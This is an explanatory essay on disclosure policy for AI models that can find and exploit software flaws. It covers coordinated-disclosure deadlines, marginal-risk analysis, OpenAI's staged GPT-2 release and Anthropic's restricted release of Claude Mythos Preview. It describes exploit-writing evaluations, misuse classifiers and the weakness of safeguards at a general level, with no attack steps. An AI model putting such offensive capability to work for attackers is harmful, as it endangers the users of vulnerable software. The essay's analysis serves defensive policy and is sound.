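# Disclosure Policy for AI Models with Offensive-Security Capabilities: Withholding and Public Threat Modelling

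## Terms and background: offensive AI, threat models and disclosure in security

An AI model has offensive-security capability when it can find weaknesses in computer systems and turn them into working attacks. People who repair software need much of the same ability, since they have to find a weakness before they can fix it. A developer that has trained such a model must decide who gets it and what to tell the public. It could sell the model to anyone, give it to a small group of organisations that run important software, or keep it in-house. It could publish its test results in full, publish a summary, or say only that the model is dangerous. In 2026 developers and governments began to withhold such models, or what the models had found. The dispute over those decisions draws on terms and practices long established in computer security.

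### What a developer can withhold

"Withholding" can refer to three separate decisions. A developer can withhold the model by not offering a finished model to the public. It can withhold the model's findings, such as a list of flaws that nobody has fixed yet. It can also withhold the evidence for its claim that the model is dangerous, meaning the test results, the test conditions, and the reasoning that leads from them to the decision. People often treat a good reason for one of these decisions as a good reason for all three.

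A developer can restrict access to a model while letting its users disclose what they find with it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, and at first required them to keep their findings inside the programme. In May 2026 it began allowing partners to share findings, tools and code with regulators, open-source maintainers and the general public, as long as they followed responsible-disclosure standards (Quartz, 2026). The change did not widen access to the model. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* put the change in the context of pressure from Washington, where lawmakers worried that limits on disclosing cyber risks would hinder defenders elsewhere.

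Withholding evidence needs its own justification. A list of unrepaired flaws helps attackers until someone repairs the flaws. A success rate, a count of attempts or the name of an outside reviewer helps attackers very little, but outsiders need those details to judge the developer's claim. A working exploit (code or input that turns a flaw into a breach) is the hard case because it is both a finding and the best proof that the model can write exploits.

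Cryptography offers a partial way round that difficulty. On a public dashboard, Anthropic lists a hash for each flaw it has reported, or plans to report, to the software's maintainers. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and it is practically impossible to recover the text from it. Once the period of secrecy ends, Anthropic publishes the details, and anyone can recompute the hash to check whether they match. The dashboard listed 7,349 hashes on 2 November 2026. The commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared in public. Readers also cannot tell from a hash whether the flaw is serious, or even real. Still, a developer that publishes hashes of the findings it withholds can be held to account for them later.

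### Finding, exploiting, intruding

"Hacking ability" is too coarse a term for what these models do because it covers several different tasks. Finding a flaw means identifying a mistake in a program that an attacker could use. Exploiting it means writing the code or input that produces a breach. Carrying out a whole intrusion means getting into an organisation's network, moving from one machine to the next and reaching some goal, such as a customer database, often while defenders are watching. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainer does not yet know about.

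One model can be strong at one of these and weak at another because mistakes matter more in some than in others. A model can find flaws despite many wrong guesses, since it can go through thousands of files in parallel and a crash is an easily detected sign that a guess is worth following up. In Anthropic's work on the Firefox browser, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the program by the time researchers had confirmed and submitted a first flaw. But a crash is only a lead, and most of the labour comes afterwards. By November 2026 Anthropic had counted 37,966 candidates from its models, which its *About this dashboard* defines as all distinct crashes or hypotheses before any checking. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. That rate may not hold for the rest, since the reviewers were prioritising the more severe findings.

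An exploit leaves less room for error because it has to get past whatever protections surround the flaw, and a near miss gains the attacker nothing. An intrusion takes more steps, and the model must keep track of what it has tried on an unfamiliar network and recover when something fails. A model that gets each step right nine times in ten would complete twenty steps in a row only about 12% of the time without retries. But an intrusion may not need a new flaw, because a stolen password or an old, unrepaired flaw can be enough, so a model that is poor at finding zero-days could still be dangerous inside a network. A result on one of the three tasks is therefore weak evidence about the others. The result also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and steps to follow.

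### Threat models and the four questions

Deciding what such a capability means for the world requires a threat model, which is a written account of what could go wrong, who could cause it, what someone is doing about it and how well that works. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (Kohnfelder and Shostack, 2025) calls it the primary engineering record of a design's security analysis and argues that companies should publish theirs. The usual method for building one comes from Adam Shostack, a security consultant who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains the method and briefly mentions a team that considers collecting pictures of identity cards when customers sign up. Suppose the team is building a bicycle-hire app.

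In this example, the answer to "What are we working on?" is the sign-up screen, the server that receives each picture and the place where the company stores it. Shostack advises teams to focus on the part they are working on, not everything the company has built. A rough sketch of where the data goes is often enough.

Shostack words the question "What can go wrong?" loosely on purpose, so that managers and engineers can both answer it without first arguing about what counts as a threat. Possible answers are that a thief could copy the whole store of pictures, an employee could browse through it, or a customer could send a picture of somebody else's card.

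To answer "What are we going to do about it?", the team can reduce a risk, for instance by encrypting the pictures, or it can remove the risk, accept it or transfer it to somebody else. In Shostack's example, the team realises that it would never use the pictures again and that protecting them would be a huge burden, so it decides not to collect them, which removes the risks from both the thief and the curious employee.

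Shostack's question "Did we do a good job?" asks whether the work was both effective and efficient. The team can check whether it found and fixed real problems and, over a longer period, whether outside testers and incident reports turn up fewer or milder problems.

The same questions apply to a model with offensive-security capability. The system under examination is the model together with its harness and the people who can use it. The things that can go wrong include a criminal customer, theft of the model, and a leak of flaws before anyone has repaired them. Withholding the model answers only the question of what to do about these threats. If a developer announces only that it is withholding a model, outsiders can't tell which threat the decision addresses or whether it works. Shostack also observes that every threat model reflects somebody's perspective. A developer will readily think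 of misuse that customers or journalists could trace back to its product, and perhaps less readily of a hospital that has to defend itself without the model.

### Open design

Security has two traditions that bear on this problem, and they seem at first to conflict. The older one distrusts secrecy. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed six principles for military ciphers. The second held that a cipher system must not require secrecy, and that an enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. Only the key, which is short and easy to change, had to stay secret. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, draws the general lesson that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and be able to replace them easily.

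In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder applied the idea to computers, calling it open design. They give three arguments for it on a page that Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles*, a set of university lecture slides. First, if protection depends on keys rather than on attackers' ignorance, many reviewers can examine the mechanism without weakening it. Second, sceptical users can check whether the system is good enough for their purposes. Third, keeping the design of a widely distributed system secret is unrealistic. They note in a footnote that people used to military security did not all agree. These people accepted that a mechanism should not depend on ignorance, but some would still have kept the design secret, because an unknown system is harder to break into and probing it carries a greater risk of detection.

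Open design does not oblige anyone to publish a dangerous tool. Kerckhoffs, Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about systems that protect something. The equivalent here is a developer's safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that should stop a released model from helping with attacks, along with the rules about who gets access. If the safeguards fail as soon as somebody describes how they work, they were not protecting much, and no outsider could have known that beforehand. The model itself is a poor secret by Kerckhoffs's standard, because a developer cannot make a stolen copy useless the way a cipher clerk can make a stolen key useless by changing it. Keeping the model secret still has some value, but a policy that depends on that alone would fail if the model were stolen.

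### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

The other tradition accepts secrecy for a limited time. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maintainer first and the public later, usually by a fixed deadline. The maintainer has time to write a patch before the flaw is public, and the deadline is a reason to write it. The deadline also means users eventually learn about the danger even if the maintainer does nothing.

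CERT/CC, a long-established American coordination centre, publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists, under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reserves the right under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* to publish just as early when a vendor does not respond or will not agree to a reasonable timetable. Project Zero, a Google team that searches for zero-days, gave vendors 90 days to produce a patch under its *90+30 policy*, in force from 2021. If a vendor met that deadline, the team waited another 30 days before publishing details, so that users could install the patch.

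In November 2026 both Project Zero and Anthropic decided that these periods had become too long. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) gives Project Zero's reasons. Language models have made it more likely that several parties, some of them malicious, will find the same bug, so it may not stay secret for three months. Attackers can also use a model to work out a flaw from its patch, which makes the extra 30 days largely pointless. And the team now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, which is too many to negotiate case by case. The new rule counts only from the day of the report. A flaw that the vendor patched on day 83 would have become public on day 113 under the old rule, and becomes public on day 90 under the new one. A flaw patched on day 47 stays secret longer than before, until day 90 instead of day 77, although that reverses once the deadline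 drops to 60 days in February 2027.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) uses similar reasoning. The company reports, without giving a rate, that different parties are rediscovering the same flaws more often. Its full policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, also lets a maintainer who is making progress ask for two more weeks.

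| Organisation | Usual deadline | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days from the first report | Active exploitation, unusually serious or trivial threats, flaws that require a change to a standard |
| CISA | As early as 45 days after the first attempt at contact, if the vendor does not cooperate | Schedules negotiated with the vendor |
| Project Zero, as Silvanovich announced | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | Active exploitation, details already public, vendor's request, rare special cases |
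| Anthropic | 90 days; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 for high and critical severity and 45 for the rest | 7 days under active exploitation; more time for unusually complex repairs |

The two November policies disagree on whether to delay technical details after a patch, a question that also matters for models. Anthropic will still generally wait 30 days after a patch before it publishes full details, while Project Zero has dropped that wait as a source of false comfort. Which policy is right depends on the attacker. An attacker with a strong model can reconstruct the flaw from the patch, so the wait mainly withholds information from defenders, but an attacker without such a model may still need the write-up. Silvanovich treats the time from patch to attack as zero and calls this a reasonable though imperfect model, but offers no measurements to support it.

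Shorter deadlines also carry risks, which is why Project Zero is phasing them in. Vendors told the team that a sudden cut would expose users to unpatched flaws and lead vendors to fix bugs with deadlines before worse bugs without them. They also warned that some vendors might decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. The backlog partly supports these objections. Of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by early November, it knew of patches for 629, about 12%. Patches lag behind reports, so the share should rise. Even so, Anthropic acknowledged that some severe flaws had already passed its own 90-day limit without being published, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

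### Why a model is not like a flaw

Coordinated disclosure works because a maintainer can repair the flaw, and the repair removes most of the reason for secrecy. There is no equivalent repair for a model's ability to find flaws. Even if maintainers patch every flaw a model has found so far, it can search other programs or later versions of the same ones. There is therefore no obvious date when withholding the model stops being necessary.

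Developers have still borrowed from the tradition. A defender-first window, which gives selected defenders a model before everyone else, resembles the head start that a maintainer gets with a single flaw. Its proper length is much harder to work out, because it depends on how quickly thousands of unrelated projects can make repairs and how soon somebody else builds a comparable model. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposed a process in which developers would tell one another about significant risks in their models and ways to reduce them. This process suits a gap in a model's safeguards, which a developer can close much as a maintainer closes a flaw. It suits the underlying capability less well, because that capability is why defenders use the model.

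### Marginal risk

Whether withholding a model achieves anything depends on what attackers can do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gave this idea its standard form in the debate over AI release. It focuses on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what other models and existing tools already make possible. A model that can explain a well-known attack technique adds little risk if attackers can find the same explanation with a search engine.

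Their method has six steps, which they applied to the automated search for software flaws as of February 2024. First, they identified the threat and the people behind it, from lone hackers to states. Second, they described the existing risk, since attackers had long had tools that feed a program odd inputs until it breaks. Third, they described existing defences, such as layered protection and rewards for people who report bugs. The fourth step is to give evidence that open models add to the risk, and they knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with one. Fifth, they considered how easily defenders could respond, and noted that language models could improve defenders' tools. Finally, they stated their assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as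 models improved.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. That result describes the models of early 2024, and Silvanovich's account of attackers in late 2026 suggests that the assumption of a stable balance no longer holds. The method does not depend on the result, and Kapoor and colleagues also used it to check seven earlier studies of misuse, finding six incomplete. The cybersecurity analysis among them, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), gave no evidence of marginal risk. Its warning may still be correct, but without that evidence the size of the danger is unknown. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with what is already available.

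The marginal risk of a release depends on the baseline, which can be a world without the model or one in which the developer offers the same model through a guarded online service. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the guarded service is safe, since people can get round its safeguards too. If ten successive models are each 5% more capable than the last, and each is compared only with the one before it, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk while capability rises by more than 60% overall. A careful assessment would therefore also compare each model with what was available on a fixed date in the past. Marginal risk falls once attackers have a substitute, meaning another model or tool that does the job adequately. Withholding a model therefore delays attackers, and its value depends on how long the delay lasts and what defenders do in that time.

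Marginal risk cannot settle a release decision by itself. Kapoor and colleagues note that their framework provides no way to weigh benefits against risks, leaves out the harm of withholding a model and cannot address unforeseen dangers. For models with offensive-security capability, the harm of withholding is unusually concrete, since it includes flaws that defenders would have found and repaired if they had access to the model.

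### From no release to open weights

"Release" is a matter of degree. Kapoor and colleagues separate what a developer releases (the model, its training data, its code) from who may have it and for what purposes, and they add that the answers can change over time. The most closed option is for the developer to keep the model to itself. Under restricted access, it offers the model only to vetted users or organisations and keeps the weights, the numerical parameters that make the model work. A more open option is to offer the model to the general public through an online service with safeguards. The most open option is to publish the weights for anyone to download. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step.

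A developer that runs the model on computers it controls can monitor for misuse, block accounts or withdraw the model. Monitoring is less reliable in security than in many other fields because a request to find flaws in a program may come from its maintainer or from a thief, and the two requests can look alike, as Kapoor and colleagues point out. Vetting users in advance reduces this problem, but the developer must then decide which defenders should have access.

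Open weights remove these controls. Users can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor them, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Limits on who may download the model are hard to enforce, as Meta found with its first LLaMA model in March 2023. Open weights also help defenders. A bank could examine its own code without sending it to an outside company, and independent researchers could test the model without the developer's permission. A developer can always release the weights later but cannot recall copies already released, which is a reason to start with restricted access when a model's dangers are uncertain. This doesn't settle how long the restrictions should last, and defenders outside the chosen group go without the model in the meantime.

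## GPT-2 in 2019: a language model released in stages

In February 2019, OpenAI, a research company in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a few lines of text with several paragraphs of plausible prose. The company initially withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive text in bulk. GPT-2 was not a hacking tool, but people still cite it when a developer withholds a model as too risky.

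In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or faked social media posts, and automating spam and phishing. It published a technical paper, code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped that fewer groups would do so at first, which would give the field time to discuss the consequences.

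That time would be short. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, published a day after the announcement, Howard (2019) estimated that anyone could train such a model in a month on 80 rented graphics processors for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

### Nine months of releases

OpenAI did not give a release schedule in February. In May it announced a "staged release", in which it would publish larger versions of the model one at a time and study the effects of each. Meanwhile, other groups were building their own versions.

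| Date in 2019 | Who released a model | What the public could download |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | OpenAI | GPT-2 with 124 million parameters (first reported as 117 million) |
| May | OpenAI | GPT-2 with 355 million parameters (first reported as 345 million) |
| Late May | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Smaller versions of Grover, a model that writes fake news, with its training code |
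| 20 August | OpenAI | GPT-2 with 774 million parameters |
| 22 August | Two graduate students at Brown University | A copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 |
| September | Salesforce | CTRL, with 1.6 billion parameters |
| September | The Grover team | The largest Grover model |
| 5 November | OpenAI | The full GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters |

The fullest account of these months comes from Shevlane, in *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with many of the people involved. One of them was Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, who announced in June that he had copied the full model and planned to publish it. He had used about $43,000 worth of computing time, which Google gave him free. OpenAI's head of policy called him and explained the possible misuses in more detail, but Leahy still leaned towards release. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence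 Research Institute then told him that GPT-2 itself probably mattered little. What mattered was whether researchers who wanted time to check a model would get it, since later models might be far more dangerous. Leahy changed his mind at once and kept his copy private. (It also turned out to be much weaker than the original.)

Several companies held back too. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs followed OpenAI's schedule, though AI21 said it thought the danger was overemphasised. Nvidia published code for training an even larger model but not the model itself. The Brown students, by contrast, published their copy to show that anyone determined could make one. Google had supplied their computing time as well. One of the students thought the company wanted to show off its own chips, which for a while were the easiest hardware for training models like GPT-2.

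Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success, because malicious actors had to wait roughly four to seven months to download a comparable model. The delay can be much shorter. When Stability AI began a similar release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the weights leaked 12 days after the company first offered access to a hosted version, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

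When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said that researchers could use the model to build better detectors, that the largest version was only slightly more convincing than the one already public, and that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. It also said it wanted to complete the process as a test case for other developers. Others had published larger models since August. OpenAI presented the release as the continuation of its plan, but a senior member of the company told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

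### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI published a release-strategy report in August and revised it in November. The evidence came from OpenAI's own tests, monitoring, and four university partners that had access to the unreleased model under a restrictive licence.

Researchers at Cornell tested whether readers believed GPT-2's text. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In a later Cornell survey, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. OpenAI treated the 0.19-point increase over the 774-million version as a reason to release the full model. The increase over the 355-million version, which it had published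 in May, was 0.84 points, and OpenAI never said how large an increase would have stopped the release.

A team at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 on texts from four ideological positions, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that extremists could then use it to produce propaganda for each. The team did not show whether extremists would do so, or whether machine-written propaganda would win more recruits than propaganda written by people.

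Detection went less well. OpenAI thought a working detector would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, but its own was right about 95% of the time on text from the full model. The gap matters because most text is written by people. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 articles are machine-written, and the detector errs on 5% of each kind. It would catch 950 machine-written articles and wrongly flag 4,950 human-written ones, so about five in six flags would be false. With an error rate of 0.1%, it would catch 999 and wrongly flag 99.

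The poor detection results also weaken the finding on misuse. OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but found no code written for these purposes and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. A spammer who ran the model on a private machine would have left few traces, and OpenAI's best tool for detecting the output was unreliable. The 774-million version had also been public for only eleven weeks. The monitoring is decent evidence that nobody was running a large and clumsy campaign with GPT-2, but it couldn't rule out smaller or more careful use.

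### A list of risks without an assessment

Most of this evidence did not exist when OpenAI made its decision. In February 2019 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, criticised that lack of evidence without taking a position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model. It said the company had published a bullet-point list of dangers, "failing to provide any semblance of a rigorous risk assessment", while denying outsiders the access they needed to study those dangers or find ways to reduce them. Powerful actors could build their own version anyway. OpenAI had also let a few journalists try the full model before it published the research, and alarming headlines followed.

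EFF also rejected the term "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. Unlike someone who reports a software flaw, OpenAI had set no publication date and had no vendor to notify, because the weakness was in how people judge what they read.

The criticism was fair in February, when OpenAI had published test scores and sample texts but nothing on whether readers would believe the output, how much money a propagandist would save, or which attackers lacked an alternative. OpenAI later published part of this assessment and a large set of sample outputs, but most researchers still had no access to the larger models. The Grover team's lead author told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his group only a demonstration of a smaller version, without the weights, so the group built its own model. The Brown students had also initially wanted to study GPT-2. By limiting research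 access, OpenAI gave capable people a reason to build copies, which shortened the delay it gained by withholding the model.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that a neutral third party choose who gets early access during a staged release. Outside auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering findings.

OpenAI's staff had explained part of their thinking on the day of the announcement in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. Miles Brundage pointed out that researchers had often left models or code unpublished, but that giving misuse as the reason, and doing so openly enough to start a debate, was new. Another member of the policy team later told Shevlane that AI researchers were the wrong people to judge some of the risks. They could help build detectors,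 but judging how someone might use the model to bring down a government was a job for disinformation experts.

The company's main argument was that the field needed practice. A senior member told Shevlane that progress was rapid, and that if the field did not start changing its publication habits while doing so still seemed like a joke, it would not be ready five years later when it mattered. This argument has considerable merit, because a developer that waits until an emergency to work out how to vet partners or contact rival laboratories will probably do it badly, and a mistake with GPT-2 would have done little harm. But the same person also called the decision partly symbolic, and readers could not tell how much of the announcement was a warning about GPT-2 and how much was practice for something else. A developer can avoid that confusion by publishing its estimate of the present danger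 separately from its reasons for practising.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

EFF and OpenAI disagreed partly because neither had an established way to judge who would benefit from publication. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) tried to provide one in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They set aside the general benefits of open science and asked only whether publishing research would cause more misuse than it prevented.

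How much publication helps attackers depends largely on whether they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another anyway, and on whether they could understand and apply it. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use a result but could not have produced it. A paper helps experts who lacked the idea, code helps less skilled people, and trained weights help those who cannot afford the training. OpenAI published the paper and some of the code, so its policy mainly held back people without money or computing time. Leahy thought the published code was about 80% of what he needed.

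Shevlane and Dafoe rule out the popular argument that publishing does no harm because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons this way, no group will ever withhold anything. Shevlane and Dafoe propose that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

For publication to help security, defenders must be able to get and use the knowledge, somebody must work on a solution, and an effective solution must exist and be cheap enough to spread. Software flaws usually meet these conditions, since a vendor can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper on a weakness in master-key locks, where the only complete remedy was to replace locks by hand in buildings around the world. They consider much AI misuse closer to the lock case. For example, criminals who faked a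 chief executive's voice over the telephone exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than with software flaws.

For GPT-2, some of these factors favour release and others favour withholding. A government could have trained its own model, so withholding did little against the attacker Howard feared most. He also thought defence would need many people using the same tools, and those without $100,000 would have to wait for them. But the defence he had in mind was spotting and countering machine-written text, which depended partly on detectors that never became accurate enough. Models that find software flaws differ because defenders can patch those flaws, though often slowly.

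### What one harmless release can show

In its February 2019 announcement, OpenAI expressed concern about the harm GPT-2 might do and admitted doubt. It did not use the phrase "too dangerous to release", which appears in headlines such as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). The harms OpenAI had feared never materialised, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026). Some people conclude that later warnings are hype as well, but their inference starts from a stronger warning than the one OpenAI gave.

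The lack of visible harm also has more than one possible explanation. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be useful to propagandists, the delay may have given others time to prepare, or some misuse may have gone unnoticed. The first seems the most likely, because anyone could download an equivalent model from August 2019 and the feared harms still did not appear. OpenAI thought that misuse would become more likely once such models wrote more reliably. This is a reason to think the warning about GPT-2 was premature, but it is very weak evidence about a model with different abilities.

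One false alarm should still lower people's trust somewhat. A reader who thinks such warnings are equally likely to have any success rate from 0% to 100% would give the first warning a one-in-two chance of being right and, after one failure, would give the next a one-in-three chance. That drop is far from showing that the next warning is false, and the calculation assumes that the reader knows nothing else about the new model. Direct evidence, such as the working attacks that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, should count for much more.

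Howard reported that many language researchers thought OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 to generate publicity. Shevlane explains that such suspicion is almost unavoidable because a powerful new ability is grounds for both alarm and scientific credit, so a developer can hardly warn about its model without also praising it. The publicity is a good reason to demand evidence, but the danger may still be real.

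The GPT-2 case is a reason to be less confident in predictions about timing. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, as conceding that someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of predicting when. By 2024, anyone could train a GPT-2-class model from scratch for about $20.

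## Claude Mythos Preview: the decision to withhold and what was published

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and said that it did not plan to offer it to the public. The commentator thezvi wrote in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 had come from general caution about a model it did not yet understand, while Anthropic specifically feared a supply of working attacks on every major operating system and browser. How far that contrast holds depends on the evidence, and Anthropic published much more of it on the day than OpenAI had in February 2019. It included a technical report from Anthropic's red team (staff who attack systems to test them) and a 244-page system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

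### Reasons, partners and terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argued that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company expected this ability to spread soon, perhaps to developers with no commitment to using it safely, and wanted defenders to repair the most important software before then. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) predicted that such models would favour defenders in the long run, as earlier bug-finding tools had, but said attackers could gain first if developers released the models carelessly. Mythos Preview's ability to attack software came from general progress in coding and reasoning rather than specific training, so rivals would probably develop the same ability without aiming for it.

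Six weeks later, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) gave Mythos Preview's ability to write complete attacks as one of the main reasons for restricting it. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic already sold to anyone, had found serious flaws almost everywhere the red team looked, but it could rarely turn them into attacks. Evidence that Mythos Preview can exploit flaws is therefore a stronger argument for withholding it than a long list of flaws it has found.

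Anthropic gave the model to eleven named partners: the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Participants were allowed to use the model only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input and $125 per million of output. It also promised a public report within 90 days, and published one after 45. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reported in May that the Pentagon was deploying Mythos to find and patch flaws across the US government while hurrying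 to stop using Anthropic's products.

Within the programme, Anthropic relied on choosing its users well. According to its *System Card* (2026), automated classifiers watched for suspicious uses, such as writing computer worms, but did not block them, because legitimate defenders need to do much of the same work. Anthropic writes in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, did not require it to withhold the model. Outsiders therefore could not check the decision to withhold it against a rule Anthropic had written beforehand.

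Before ending the restriction, Anthropic wanted safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them first on a less capable Opus model. It set no date and published no test that the safeguards had to pass. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built robust enough safeguards. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards. Anthropic had not defined "robust enough", so readers had no standard for judging the change.

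### What outsiders could check in April

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that some of their claims were hard to verify. Over 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, and publishing the details would have helped attackers.

| Claim on 7 April | What Anthropic published | Could an outsider check it then? |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser | Totals, without a list | No |
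| A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let attackers crash machines remotely | A technical account of a patched flaw | Yes for the flaw, but not for the claim that the model found it unaided |
| A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library | A technical account of a patched flaw | Yes for the flaw, with the same limit |
| A working attack giving full control of some FreeBSD servers | A description and a public identifier for the flaw | Largely, with the same limit |
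| A browser attack that combined four flaws | A short description; hashes for two browser attacks | No |
| 181 working Firefox exploits, against two for Opus 4.6 | The test's design and scores | Only the design, since repeating the test required the model |
| Complete control of ten fully patched programs in about 7,000 runs | Scores from an internal test on open-source code | No |

The checkable cases are good evidence that the model could find old, subtle flaws in heavily examined programs. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and turned up the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warned against quoting that figure alone, since nobody could have predicted which run would succeed. They judged the FFmpeg flaw less than critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack. Anthropic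 chose all these examples, so they don't show how the model performed on average.

People had reviewed very few of the remaining findings. As of April, Anthropic's outside contractors had checked 198 reports, fewer than one in ten even if "thousands" meant only 2,000. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues estimated from this sample that, if the agreement held for the rest, the model had found more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones.

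Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May gave results for 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, judged 1,587 of them real and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical. That is 69% of the real findings, well below the 89% in the small April sample, even though the May figure includes findings that reviewers lowered from critical to high. Applying the May rates to all 6,202 findings with those ratings gives about 3,900 serious flaws. This much larger review therefore supported the claim of "thousands", but the model's severity ratings were less reliable than they had appeared in April.

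The week after the announcement, *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, had complained that readers had seen a "highlight reel" and did not know how often the model raised false alarms. Agreement on severity does not measure the false-alarm rate, and a model that produces thousands of false alarms still needs skilled people to sort through them. Carlini and colleagues had partly addressed this for memory errors, where a standard tool automatically confirms whether a crash is real, and had not yet found a false positive in FFmpeg. That result does not extend to flaws in a program's logic, which often cause no crash. The May review put the false-alarm rate at 9.4% for the serious open-source findings that people had checked, but the model had already filtered these by reviewing its own reports.

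### What "181 exploits" counted

The most widely quoted evidence of Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits is a Firefox test described in its system card. Testers gave the model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in the browser's JavaScript engine and asked it to write code that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. They ran five attempts per group, 250 in total. Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 181 attempts, or 72%, and gained partial control in another 29. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

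The 181 successful attempts to exploit Firefox almost all used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already patched in the next version. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that stops code in a web page from reaching the rest of the computer. When testers removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Overall, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and not reliably.

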